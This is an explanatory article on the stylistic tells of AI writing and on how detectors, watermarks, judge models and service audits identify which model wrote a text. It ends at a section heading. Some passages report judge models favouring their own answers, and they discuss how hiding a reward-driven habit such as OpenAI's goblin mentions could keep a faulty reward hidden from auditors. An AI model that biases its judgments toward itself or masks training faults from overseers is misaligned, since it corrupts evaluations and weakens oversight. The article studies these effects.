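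These figures show that the effect could be large for strong tells, but real training data may differ a lot from a random sample of the web. Companies can filter out AI text, and they also use sources such as books. AI text is unevenly distributed, too. In the first half of 2026, Pew's detector flagged about 1% of pages on .edu and .gov sites, roughly the same rate as for pages from before ChatGPT.

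Edited AI text is probably the hardest kind to filter out of training data. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) compared 37,760 papers on language technology from before and after ChatGPT's release. They also had GPT-3.5 improve 3,000 passages from the earlier papers, using prompts based on those colleagues and students said they used. Both comparisons showed a move towards more complex wording, such as "enhance" instead of "improve". An author who deletes "delve" from an AI-polished paragraph may well leave "enhance", and a later model would then learn this less noticeable habit from text that looks human.

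Such editing may also make training text more uniform. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a study in which three models rewrote thousands of human texts and reduced the variation in the texts' complexity by 21% to 50%. In papers published at CHI, however, vocabulary became more varied after 2023.

Text that people write to avoid being mistaken for AI would train models away from the best-known signs of AI writing. Training data will contain fewer em dashes in good prose if careful writers give them up, and more mistakes in otherwise competent writing if writers add them on purpose. Both effects are plausible, but nobody has a reliable count of such writers, so the effects may be tiny.

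Post-training can override what a model learns from the web. In Graphite's articles, Claude Opus 5.5 used em dashes at about one seventy-fifth of the rate found on recent web pages with known dates, so the return of AI text to training data hasn't made em dashes common again in Claude's writing. That return may matter more for habits that no company is trying to remove, although when OpenAI reused answers containing goblins in fine-tuning, the text took a far more direct route than the open web.

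Juzek says only that AI-influenced training data "may" amplify these shifts. Pew's study measures how much of the text is available to train on, but doesn't test how it affects a model. A direct test would train two copies of a small model on the same collection, but for one copy, replace suspected AI text with human text on similar subjects. Giving both the same post-training and then comparing how often they use "enhance" would show whether the effect persists after post-training.

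### Writing "like a human" and "like an AI"

Commentary about AI style also enters training data, with examples labeled as AI writing. Pew's article includes a sample paragraph marked as written by AI, which has em dashes, "delving", "pivotal" and the sentence "it's not just information, it's influence". A model trained on many such pages could learn what people believe AI writing looks like, regardless of what models actually produce.

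Stereotypes in the training data could affect a model's response to a request to write "like an AI" more than its ordinary answers. It might use "delve" and several em dashes, even if it no longer uses either by default. Asked to write "like a human", it might avoid dashes and add a few casual mistakes because guides recommend this, although many people use dashes and spell correctly. In both cases, it would be imitating a stereotype that may be out of date.

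Chatbots usually receive instructions that identify them as AI. If a model has learned to associate AI with certain phrases, those instructions could make it slightly more likely to use the phrases in ordinary answers, and the stereotype would then help preserve the habit people complain about. This is speculation, and dashes have nearly disappeared from the newest models' writing, so any such effect on dashes can't be very strong.

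Researchers could test these ideas by asking models to write the same article three times, once with no mention of style, once "like a human" and once "like an AI". They would need some models whose training data ended before the em dash became known as a sign of AI writing, and some whose data ended later. If commentary on AI writing shapes what models produce when asked to sound like an AI, that request should make the later models add more dashes than the earlier ones do, even if the later models use fewer by default. To rule out other changes between versions, researchers could then train two copies of one small model, one with the commentary in its training data and one without.

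## Whether style still identifies AI text and its source

Now that the newest models hardly use em dashes, it is tempting to think that AI text will soon be unrecognizable. The argument is short:

1. People and software recognize AI text by its tells.
2. Training removes the tells.
3. Therefore, people and software will stop recognizing AI text.

Training has removed several of the well-known tells of AI writing, such as the em dash and "delve", so a reader who relies on a checklist of them will miss more and more AI text. A trained classifier can still identify AI text by its style because it doesn't need those tells. It depends on the wider set of habits that software can measure, and training has removed few of these. Graphite counted only 4% fewer in Claude Opus 5.5 than in Opus 5.

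A classifier can do without the famous tells because it adds up a great deal of weak evidence. Suppose a page contains 100 small choices of wording, each only 10% more likely to come from a model than from a person. If the choices were independent, together they would favour the model by

1.1^100 ≈ 14,000 to 1

Word choices in real text are correlated, so the true figure would be much lower. Still, a model that stopped using em dashes would remove only one or two of these hundred clues.

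Training can defeat a classifier if its target is more specific than a list of tells, such as one author's style. When researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on one author's books at a time, the detector Pangram flagged only 3% of the resulting passages. People can also make every method described below less reliable by deliberately disguising AI text.

### What one em dash shows

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief:

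new odds of a human author = old odds × (probability of the evidence if a person wrote the text ÷ its probability if the model did)

The part in brackets is the *likelihood ratio*. For an em dash, it depends on how often people and the model each use the mark. Graphite gives the rate in its human articles only as a baseline of 1, but found that Claude Opus 5 uses dashes about as often as those writers. Franzen gives 2.92 per 1,000 words for Opus 5, so the human rate must be roughly 3. The rate for Opus 5.5 is 0.015.

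The simplest assumption is that dashes fall at random, each independently of the others. This is a *Poisson model*, in which the chance of at least one dash in an article is 1 − e^−λ, where λ is the average number of dashes in an article of that length. For 1,000 words:

- **A person:** 1 − e^−3 ≈ 0.950
- **Opus 5.5:** 1 − e^−0.015 ≈ 0.0149

The likelihood ratio is 0.950 ÷ 0.0149, or about 64. If an editor first thought Opus 5.5 was four times as likely as a person to have written the article, finding a dash should lead the editor to think a person is 16 times as likely as Opus 5.5. If the article has exactly one dash, the ratio is only about 10, because a person who averages three per article would usually have used more than one.

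Gregory Druck of Graphite told Franzen about a presenter who paused to explain that a person had put the em dash on a slide. The dash itself was evidence of a human author if the audience suspected Opus 5.5, but not if they suspected Opus 5, which uses dashes in articles as often as people do.

Graphite estimates that about half of new online articles in early 2026 were mainly AI-written. Suppose that of 100 new articles, people wrote 50, Opus 5.5 wrote 10, and models that use dashes at the human rate wrote 40. Under the Poisson model, about 47.5 human articles, 0.15 Opus 5.5 articles and 38 articles from the other models would contain a dash. Finding a dash in an article would therefore raise the odds that a person wrote it from even to only 1.25 to 1. The starting odds are also uncertain. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports that Graphite's estimate comes from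 running AI detectors on 55,400 web pages, and that many articles are now partly human and partly AI.

The likelihood ratio also depends on the kind of text. Opus 5.5 used 0.8 em dashes per 1,000 words in the chat answers counted by Arena, according to the Chinese news site DoNews. At that rate, a 1,000-word answer would have a 55% chance of containing at least one. If people used three per 1,000 words in similar text, the likelihood ratio would be 1.7 instead of 64.

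Real writers also break the assumptions of the Poisson model. Dashes often come in pairs around an aside, and some publications discourage them. Above all, people differ: in the eight human essays that Freeburg counted, the rates ranged from 0.3 to 17 per 1,000 words. Suppose half of all writers never use the dash and the other half average six per 1,000 words. The overall average is still three, but the evidence changes:

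| In a 1,000-word article | If all writers average three | If half never use dashes |
|---|---|---|
| At least one dash | 64 to 1 for a person | 34 to 1 for a person |
| No dash | 20 to 1 for Opus 5.5 | 2 to 1 for Opus 5.5 |

A dash is still good evidence that Opus 5.5 didn't write a text, but the absence of dashes is hardly evidence of anything. Treating text without dashes as AI-written would mean falsely accusing many people who never use them. Where the author's earlier writing is available, Miranda's advice to compare the text with it avoids much of this problem, because the comparison uses the author's own rate of dashes instead of the average.

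### What experienced readers notice

Some readers identify AI text far more accurately than they could with a checklist. In a 2025 study, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer asked participants to label 300 articles as human or AI. The majority vote of five people who often wrote with ChatGPT was wrong about only one article. These readers relied heavily on typical AI vocabulary, but they also noticed qualities such as formality and a lack of originality, which don't change when a company trains its model to avoid a list of words.

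A panel is much more accurate than its members. If each of five readers were wrong 10% of the time, and their mistakes were independent, the majority would be wrong less than 1% of the time. A teacher who marks essays alone doesn't get this benefit. The articles in the study came from models released in 2024, and the words that models overuse have changed since then, so a reader who learned to recognize those models would need to keep practising on new ones.

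### Detectors on current models

In May 2026, critics mocked the literary magazine *Granta* for asking Claude when it investigated a story that people suspected AI had written. The author was later cleared of misconduct, and the story won the Commonwealth Short Story Prize.

Asking a chatbot whether AI wrote a text is now a fairly reasonable way to find out. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models one text at a time and a fixed set of instructions, with no web access or samples to compare. On 36,427 documents from 24 public collections, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the texts that AI had written entirely, the same share as the detector Pangram 4.1. Among 9,687 English texts whose human authorship the researchers trusted, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. One of the researchers works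 for Pangram, but the results do little to promote its product, since GPT-6.1 Sol was also about as accurate and cost $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with $376 for Pangram.

The models may have seen some of these public texts in training, so Desai and colleagues also tested them on 200 stories that postdate their training data. Accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction. Among recent news articles that Pangram classified as human, the models flagged between 0.5% and 5% as AI. Nobody knows who wrote these articles, so some flags may have been correct.

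On a smaller sample, models' accuracy at telling human from AI prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. Over the same period, em dashes nearly disappeared from the newest models' writing. Every model judged the same documents, so the rise shows that the models became better judges. It doesn't show that newer AI text is as easy to recognize as older text.

Other tests broadly support the low error rates of the best detectors. *Synthetic Sources* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human texts and 200 texts from GPT-5.3, Gemini 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5. With only 200 human texts, the actual false-positive rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. Detectors also vary in quality. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) ranked seven and scored Pangram at 0.982, GPTZero at 0.909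 and Originality.ai at 0.897. Originality.ai caught more AI text but also flagged more human text.

A detector's false-positive rate depends on which results count as AI use. GPTZero and Pangram can label a text "mixed" as well as "human" or "AI". According to *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), both rarely label human essays "AI". But if a university counted "mixed" as AI use and also accepted GPTZero's low-confidence verdicts, GPTZero's false-positive rate would rise about tenfold.

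The categories "human" and "AI" become doubtful when AI polishes a text. Fable 5.2 recognized AI prose in 81% of cases when people supplied the ideas and AI wrote or edited the prose, compared with 96.5% when AI had written the text entirely. Some of the polished texts had hardly changed. In the most lightly edited version of one collection, AI had altered a median of 2% of the words, so calling such a text human is arguably correct.

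### When a small error rate is too high

A false-positive rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the texts are human. Suppose a teacher checks 1,000 essays, 10 of them written by AI, with a detector that catches all 10 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The teacher will accuse about 20 students, and about half of them will be innocent. With the false-positive rate of one in 9,687 from Desai and colleagues' test of Gemini 4 Carbon, the teacher probably wouldn't accuse any innocent students.

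The AI conference NeurIPS used the detector Pangram to screen one category of submissions in 2026 and rejected 178 of them (18.4%) without review, according to Nakajima and Mizuno's *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026). In the paper's own test, Pangram wrongly flagged one of 5,000 scientific abstracts written before ChatGPT's release. Even at several times that error rate, it would probably have wrongly flagged at most one or two of the about 970 NeurIPS submissions.

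A detector that is accurate on average can still be unfair to particular groups. Jagadeesan and colleagues cite research from 2023 in which detectors tended to misclassify text by people writing in English as a second language. Detectors have improved since then, but an institution that uses one should test it on writing by the kinds of people whose work will be checked.

### Clues in what a text says

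AI text can be recognizable by its ideas as well as its style. Desai and colleagues also asked models whether a person or an AI had come up with a text's ideas, meaning its claims, events and organization. When people had written stories in their own words from an AI's ideas, Fable 5.2 identified the source of those ideas 98% of the time, but Gemini 4 Argon did so only 30% of the time. A model trained to drop all its verbal habits might therefore still be recognizable by its plots and arguments, at least to some judges.

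These clues also fade when text is repeatedly reworded. *The Erosion of LLM Signatures* (2025) tested whether classifiers could tell human scientific ideas from AI ones as software paraphrased both over several rounds. The classifiers' performance fell by an average of 25.4% between the first and fifth rounds.

As a judge, Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because it contained a date earlier than the first chatbots. When it used that argument on polished texts, its accuracy on the prose fell from about 80% to 35%. Yet when Desai and colleagues changed every year in 190 texts to 2026, almost none of its verdicts changed. Claude was probably using the dates more to justify its verdicts than to reach them, which is a reason not to treat a chatbot's explanation as proof in a disciplinary case.

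### Which model wrote it

Detecting whether AI wrote a text is a different task from identifying which AI wrote it. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave several models the same prompts and trained a classifier to identify which model had produced each answer. The classifier was right 97.1% of the time on answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek, compared with 20% for random guessing.

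The classifier did almost as well when the researchers shuffled the words in each answer, so it relied mainly on which words a model uses rather than their order. The differences also remained when another model reworded, translated or summarized the answers. Translation replaces the original words, so some of the differences must lie in the content, such as which points a model makes and how much detail it gives.

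Classifiers are less accurate when the models have less freedom. Geng and colleagues had models polish scientific abstracts, then trained the same kind of classifier to identify the source. The classifiers could tell two models apart about 80% to 90% of the time, but were only about 60% accurate with four. They also mistook at least 20% of the human abstracts for AI text. A polished abstract keeps much of its author's wording and nearly all of its content, which leaves less room for the model's own habits.

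General models can now identify which company's model wrote a text without special training. Desai and colleagues collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces from 34 models made by 11 companies. Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. This fits Graphite's finding that most tells belong to a single model family. However, no single tell is enough. *Your dashes suggest which model you’re copy-pasting from*, a blog post, counted dashes in 17 models' answers to the same five questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 put spaces around all 62 of its em dashes, while GPT-5 used no spaces around 87 of its 89. But GPT-5.5 used each style 13 times, and apps can change dashes as people type or paste. The blogger concluded that dashes alone can't identify most models.

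The same method can identify people. Fable 5.2 correctly identified the reviewer in 55% of 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference, none of which had ever been public. It was most accurate for reviewers whose other writing was likely to be in its training data. Reviewers' opinions and specialist knowledge may have helped identify them as much as their style did. Even so, the method is a risk to people who want to stay anonymous online.

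### Models that sound like other models

Opus 5.5 and the other judges did much worse on texts from the remaining eight companies, naming the right company at most 35% of the time. The judges usually mistook Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, for Claude, and they mistook Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models for GPT. Desai and colleagues suggest that distillation may be the reason, as cmart had already suggested for Kimi K3.

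The resemblances between Kimi and Claude and between Qwen and GPT are probably real, because judges who just guessed a famous company whenever they were unsure would have had no reason to match the models this way. But the resemblances don't prove that one company trained its model on another's answers. They could also arise because companies collect training text from a web that contains a lot of chatbot output, and may buy example answers from the same suppliers.

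Nakajima and Mizuno trained a detector only on abstracts rewritten by a late-2024 version of GPT-4o, and it caught 99.5% of those rewritten by Llama 3.3, which Meta released at about the same time. This is a further reason for caution, because models of the same generation can evidently share a vocabulary even when they come from different companies. Researchers could test whether distillation passes on a style by training two copies of a small model, one on Claude's answers and one on human answers to the same questions, and seeing which copy a classifier mistakes for Claude.

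When one model inherits another's style, attributions to the original model also become less reliable. Suppose a collection has 80 texts from Claude and 20 from Kimi K3, and a judge labels 98% of the first group and 70% of the second "Claude". It will give that label about 92 times and be wrong 14 times, so the label is right only 85% of the time even though the judge recognizes 98% of Claude's texts.

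### How a fingerprint expires

A classifier knows only the models it has learned from. To measure how quickly that knowledge goes out of date, Nakajima and Mizuno took 4,000 abstracts that the scientific journal *PNAS* had published between 2009 and 2018. They had 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite them, trained detectors on the results, and set each detector to flag 1% of human abstracts. These are some of the results:

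| Trained on rewrites by | Tested on rewrites by | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| The same version | Each of the 23 versions | 99.9% (median) |
| Earlier OpenAI versions | GPT-5 | 26.6% |
| Earlier Meta versions | Muse-Glimmer | 3.8% |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI versions from GPT-5 on | At most 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5 | Qwen3.8 | 86% |

Most updates did little to hinder detection. For 18 of the 20 versions that had predecessors in the study, a detector trained only on those predecessors caught at least 85% of the rewrites. Detection collapsed for GPT-5 and for Muse-Glimmer, the first model in Meta's Muse family that anyone could download. Those two also differed most in vocabulary from their company's nearest earlier version.

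The detector trained on GPT-4 flagged 1% of human abstracts but at most 0.6% of those rewritten by OpenAI's models from GPT-5 on. Yet detectors trained on the newer models caught nearly all of their rewrites. The newer models had lost the style that identified GPT-4's text, but their own style was just as easy for a detector to learn.

Retraining on every version doesn't fully solve the problem. When Nakajima and Mizuno ran all 23 specialized detectors together and flagged an abstract if any of them objected, they caught nearly every rewrite but also flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. If the detectors' mistakes had been independent, the figure would have been

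1 − 0.99^23 ≈ 21%

A single detector trained on all the versions flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts, but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Pangram's version 3.3.2 missed most of those rewrites. Its good results elsewhere are consistent with this, because a short abstract that a model has only rewritten is harder to recognize than a whole AI-written article, and Desai and colleagues tested a later version of Pangram. A detector's published accuracy therefore applies only to the models and kinds of text it was tested on.

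### Dating a text by its tells

Style drift makes old detectors unreliable, but it can help date a text. Wikipedia's editors group overused words by period, so an undated article full of "delve" probably comes from 2023 or 2024 if AI wrote it. Punctuation can work the same way. In the coding sessions described in *Opus 5 doesn't use em-dashes in code comments*, a comment with double hyphens probably came from Opus 5, and one with an em dash from an earlier Claude model.

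Detectors can do this more systematically. A detector trained on GPT-4 should flag nearly every abstract that GPT-4 rewrote, but at most 0.6% of those rewritten by OpenAI's later generation. If an editor already knows that one of OpenAI's models rewrote an abstract, a flag from this detector is more than 100 times as likely if the model was GPT-4 than if it was from the later generation. Detectors trained on the three GPT-5.6 models provide a second check, because they caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites.

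Style is a more reliable guide to the age of the model than to the age of the text. A text with Opus 5.5's distinctive style is very unlikely to be older than the model's release on 22 September 2026. But people can keep using an old model for years, so a text that looks like GPT-4's work could be recent. People also pick up phrases from chatbots and may keep using them after the chatbots stop.

### Watermarks and provenance records

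A watermark avoids most of these problems because it doesn't depend on how a model happens to write. In a simple version, a secret key divides the possible next tokens into two halves at every step, and the model slightly favours one half. In ordinary text, about 50% of the tokens belong to the favoured half. A detector with the key counts them and calculates

z = (favoured tokens − n ÷ 2) ÷ (½ × √n)

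where n is the length of the text in tokens. If a watermark raises the favoured share to 60%, then z is 2.8 for a text of 200 tokens, a score that unmarked text would reach by chance about once in 400 tries. For 1,000 tokens z is 6.3, which would happen by chance less than once in a billion tries. This is why watermarks are hard to detect in short texts. They also weaken in mixed ones: if a person wrote half of the 1,000 tokens, the favoured share would be about 55%, and chance would produce such a score roughly once in a thousand tries.

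This method doesn't depend on a writer's habits, so a person who often uses em dashes is no more likely to trigger the detector than anyone else. A company can also use the same key for each new model, so the watermark still works when the style changes.

The main weakness of watermarking is that it doesn't cover all AI text. OpenAI applies its watermark by default only in the EU, and Anthropic marks only text from its newer models. A company that lets people download a model doesn't control the software that picks the words, so it can't guarantee that the text will be marked. A watermark also can't distinguish an essay Claude wrote from one that a person wrote and Claude only corrected.

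A *provenance record* can make that distinction. It is information about a text's origin that travels with the file, such as a digitally signed statement or an editing history showing who added each paragraph. The record doesn't carry over when somebody copies the words into an email, so it helps little with text that circulates online. It is more useful to people who want to show that they did their own work. A student with three weeks of saved drafts has a better defence against a false accusation than any detector could provide, although the drafts can't show whether the student was copying from another screen.

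### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide systems for generating text, images, audio or video to ensure that the output carries a machine-readable mark and that software can detect it as artificial. The method must be effective, reliable, robust and compatible with other systems "as far as this is technically feasible". The requirement has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. Companies may use watermarks, another technique or a combination.

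The article exempts systems that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially change the user's input. This is awkward for a general chatbot because the same model may correct a comma in one conversation and write a whole report in the next. A company that marks all of its chatbot's output will also mark text that the law lets it leave unmarked.

Under a separate rule, organizations that use AI to publish text informing the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper with an editor can therefore often publish AI text without a label. Neither rule requires a job applicant to label a cover letter or a novelist to label a novel, though the company whose model generated the text may still have to mark it.

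A watermark in such a letter would be strong evidence that a particular company's model generated the text. A detector couldn't distinguish a human's letter from one written by an older model or a service that doesn't add watermarks, so finding no watermark would be only weak evidence of a human author.

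## What tells contribute to evaluation

Stylistic tells can bias a blind comparison of language models by revealing which model wrote an answer. They can also help testers discover that a service is running the wrong model or that something went wrong in training. A count of tells can also become a score that companies try to improve. Researchers have run experiments on biased comparisons and on checks of services, but the claim that tells help diagnose faulty training so far rests mostly on argument, supported by one well-documented case.

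### Judge models and their own writing

Developers often use one language model to grade other models' answers, because this is faster and cheaper than asking people. In a blind test, the judge gets the answers without the names of the models that wrote them. If the judge can recognize its own style, the test isn't fully blind.

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, gave models pairs of news summaries and asked which one the model had written and, separately, which was better. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time, and GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 all tended to prefer their own summaries. When GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were trained to recognize their own summaries, the models that got better at this also favoured their own summaries more. The researchers cautioned that this correlation didn't prove that recognition caused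 the preference.

A judge may also prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that much of the preference in capable models was deserved, but that judges also favoured their own answers when those were worse. Even that needn't be bias, because a judge that got a question wrong may be unable to tell which answer is right. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore measured

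self-preference = (how often a judge votes for its own inferior answer) − (how often it votes for another model's inferior answer)

On a set of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers 54.1% of the time, but only 20 percentage points more often than it voted for other models' wrong answers. Across reruns of four earlier studies, an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference disappeared. On the news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues used, GPT-4 was 18 to 23 percentage points less likely to vote for its own inferior summaries than for those of other models. That result depends on only 163 summaries and on GPT-5's judgment of which were inferior, but it weakens the best-known example of the bias. A smaller preference remained on other tasks, especially in larger models.

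Mahbub and Feng (2025) test the removal of tells most directly, in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*. They took reading-comprehension questions that a judge model had answered wrongly and another model correctly, and replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. The judges then recognized their own answers less often and chose the correct answer more often. People who compared 500 edited answers with the originals found them equally good.

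But when the judge reworded the other model's answer in its own style, the bias grew. Mahbub and Feng concluded that once the styles matched, the judge chose the answer it agreed with, which was its own. Removing tells can thus reduce a judge's bias toward its own style, but the judge can still repeat its own mistake when it compares the answers.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept style out of the test. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from the same 200 prewritten sentences, so none contributed any wording. The same models then scored the selections. Two gave nearly everything the same scores. The other eight showed no overall preference for their own selections, after adjustment for the selections' quality and each judge's strictness.

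Labels still changed the scores. Selections marked "your own selection" averaged about 4.9 out of 7, and those marked "another language model" about 4.5, whether or not the label was true. A recognizable style might affect scores as these labels did, which would be a good reason to remove it, but this is an inference because Chae and colleagues tested the labels without the style.

Judges also favour related models. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four open families judge one another's answers, with no judge scoring its own answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% of the available votes, compared with an average of 54.4% from the other three judges, a difference of 7.6 points. This comparison is needed because a judge that favours a strong family may be right. The difference was positive for all four families and averaged 6.7 points.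 By comparison, the typical gap between neighbouring models in the top ten of the AlpacaEval leaderboard was about one point.

Familiar wording may explain much of judges' preference for text from their own model family. Such text was about twice as predictable to the judge, token by token, and controlling for predictability reduced the estimated preference by 61%. This is only a correlation. Predictability depends on every choice of wording, including the unnamed tells, so removing em dashes would probably change it very little. A panel of judges from several families is a more promising remedy.

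### Voters and style control

Human voters can recognize models too. On Arena, people see two anonymous answers to the same question and vote for the better one. Someone who likes Claude and believes that it uses many em dashes could vote for the answer with the dashes. This would be harder if models had fewer well-known tells, but software could still identify them. *InterPol* (Cho and Kim, 2026) found that a trained detector could identify models by more than surface vocabulary and length.

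Voters can also reward a style without knowing whose it is. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe how Arena adjusts for this. Its ordinary ranking estimates a strength for each model from the votes, using a method called Bradley–Terry regression. Style control adds a term for the difference in style:

probability that A wins = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − b + g × z))

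Here a and b are the two models' strengths, z is the difference in style, and g is how strongly voters reward that difference. For length,

z = (tokens in A − tokens in B) ÷ (tokens in A + tokens in B)

Suppose A writes 600 tokens, B writes 300, and g is 1. Then z is one-third, and A would win 58% of the votes even if the models were equally strong. The regression attributes that advantage to length and estimates the models to be equally strong.

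Arena's first version controlled for length, which mattered most, and for headings, bold text and lists. With these controls, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Arena later tried adding controls for emoji and tone, and found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Neither version controlled for em dashes or overused words, although the method works with any feature that software can count.

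In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 showed how much style could affect a model's ranking. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that an "experimental chat version" of the Maverick model ranked second on Arena, then called LMArena, but fifth with style control. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, in which its answers were long and heavily formatted, with many emoticons. The standard version of Maverick ranked 32nd.

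In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and announced a change to its own policies. Style control removed only a small part of the gap between the two versions. Tone and emoticons, which style control didn't yet cover, may explain some of the rest, but the versions may also have differed in substance. Small differences in score can move a model many places in the ranking.

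Style control relies on votes that people happened to cast, so if longer answers are also more accurate, the regression may attribute some of the effect of accuracy to style. It also doesn't correct for loyalty, because g is the same for every model. If voters recognize Claude and favour it, most of their support still counts as Claude's strength.

Arena has corrected for one advantage that may involve familiarity. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the rankings have since May 2026 included votes from battles that begin partway through an ordinary chat. Models did better in these battles if the earlier replies came from a model by the same company, so Arena added a term to the regression to adjust for this. Users may like a continuation in a familiar style, but a model may also work better with replies from its own family.

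Removing tells makes a vote fairer if it stops people from recognizing the models. It can also give one company an advantage. If voters have come to dislike em dashes, a model that drops them can rise in the ranking without giving better answers.

### Checking which model a service runs

Many developers use models through another company's servers. That company could save money by substituting a cheaper model or by *quantizing* the advertised one, which means storing its numbers less precisely. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test for such changes. It works like this:

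1. Send the same prompts to a trusted copy of the model and to the service, several times each.
2. Measure the similarity of any two answers to a prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token or character.
3. Calculate the average similarity within each set of answers and between the two sets.
4. Combine the averages into a distance, D.

D = (similarity within the trusted set) + (similarity within the service's set) − 2 × (similarity between the sets)

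Suppose two trusted answers match at 12 of 50 positions on average, two answers from the service also match at 12, and a trusted answer and a service answer match at 9. Then D = 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If both sets of answers came from the same model, the three averages would be similar and D would be close to zero. To check whether chance could explain the 6, the tester shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and recalculates D. If almost none of the shuffles gives a D of 6 or more, the service is probably running something different.

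With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting a quantized or watermarked model, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. It detected nearly every swap of one model for another, but only about three-quarters of some swaps within the Llama family. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services that offered Llama models in summer 2024 and found that the models from 11 of them differed from the versions Meta had released. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies tested, and all of its services passed. Gao and colleagues disclose this and say that the company had no part in the research.

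The test doesn't use a list of tells. It treats an em dash like any other token, as one position that matches or differs. It compares text with the advertised model's output rather than with human writing, so it would still work if that model had lost all its famous habits. It would become weaker only if different models came to write almost identically. The test can detect quantization, which doesn't replace the model, and this suggests that very small differences are enough.

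A failed test shows a difference but not the reason for it. A company that openly adds a watermark to an open model could fail for that reason alone. A dishonest company can also make itself harder to catch. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examined tactics such as sending only some requests to the substitute. If a fraction f of requests go there, the expected distance shrinks to

f² × (distance if every request went to the substitute)

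so a company that swaps the model for one request in five leaves only 4% of the usual signal.

A later test, from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), needs only one answer per prompt from the service. *DiFR* (2025) explains that the tester draws about 100 answers from a trusted copy, uses that copy's probabilities to rank the service's answer among them, and repeats this for many prompts. If the models are the same, the service's answers should be equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. The test requires access to the trusted model's probabilities, which users of closed models often lack.

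*KBF* (2026) identifies models by the limits of their knowledge instead of their style, partly because style can change with the prompt or the way a company runs the model. It compares a reseller's service with the official one, so it also works for closed models. In tests on 16 services, it detected all 155 model substitutions that would have made economic sense. It raised no false alarms in 16 checks of a service against itself, but with so few checks, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 17%.

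Removing named tells therefore does little harm to formal checks, but it may deprive users of an informal warning. Someone who pays for Claude Opus 5.5 and gets answers full of em dashes has a reason to run one of these tests, and would lose that clue if every model stopped using them.

### An odd habit as a symptom

OpenAI models' habit of mentioning goblins is the best example of a tell that exposed a fault in training. OpenAI notes that the habit didn't show up as a drop in test scores or a spike in a training measurement. People noticed the odd word, and OpenAI traced it to a reward for playful language.

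Some people might conclude that companies should be slow to suppress a model's odd habits. If OpenAI had told its models never to mention goblins and had not looked for the cause, the reward would still have encouraged other habits, perhaps joking when users needed plain answers, and later models would have kept learning from it. An auditor who tested only the finished product would have seen no goblins and had no reason to examine the reward.

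Codex shows that an instruction can hide a habit without removing it. However, OpenAI had already found the cause when it added the instruction against mentioning creatures. It also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, so anyone could see the habit return. Publishing an instruction can also help auditors, because they can see what the company was trying to suppress.

Training a model to avoid a tell, without changing the reward that caused it, could hide more of the problem. If OpenAI had penalized the word "goblin" but kept the reward for playfulness, auditors could not have restored the word by deleting a line of text, and the reward might have produced a less noticeable habit.

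But companies can study a habit without leaving it in their products, because they can count words in far more text than any user reads. Use of "goblin" rose by 175% after GPT-5.1. If a word that appeared in one answer in 10,000 rose by that much, a million answers would contain it about 275 times instead of 100, but someone who read a thousand answers would probably not see it. A company can save those counts, compare how its reward signals score answers with and without the word, and remove the cause. OpenAI did this, and says the investigation gave its researchers new tools for auditing models.

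This is a good reply for a company that checks its training records, but it is less reassuring for outside auditors, who don't have them. Even OpenAI's first check covered goblins only because a researcher had happened to notice them. Software that lists every overused phrase, as the first steps of Paech and colleagues' method do, would depend less on luck. An odd word isn't always the result of a reward, though, as OLMo's "serendipity" showed.

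No one seems to have tested whether suppressing tells makes faulty rewards harder to find. Researchers could train several small models with a deliberately faulty reward that also encourages an odd word. They could leave the word alone in some models, forbid it by instruction in others, and train it away in the rest. Auditors who didn't know about the reward would then try to identify it. If they succeeded equally often in all three groups, the case for keeping odd habits visible would be much weaker.

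### When the count becomes the goal

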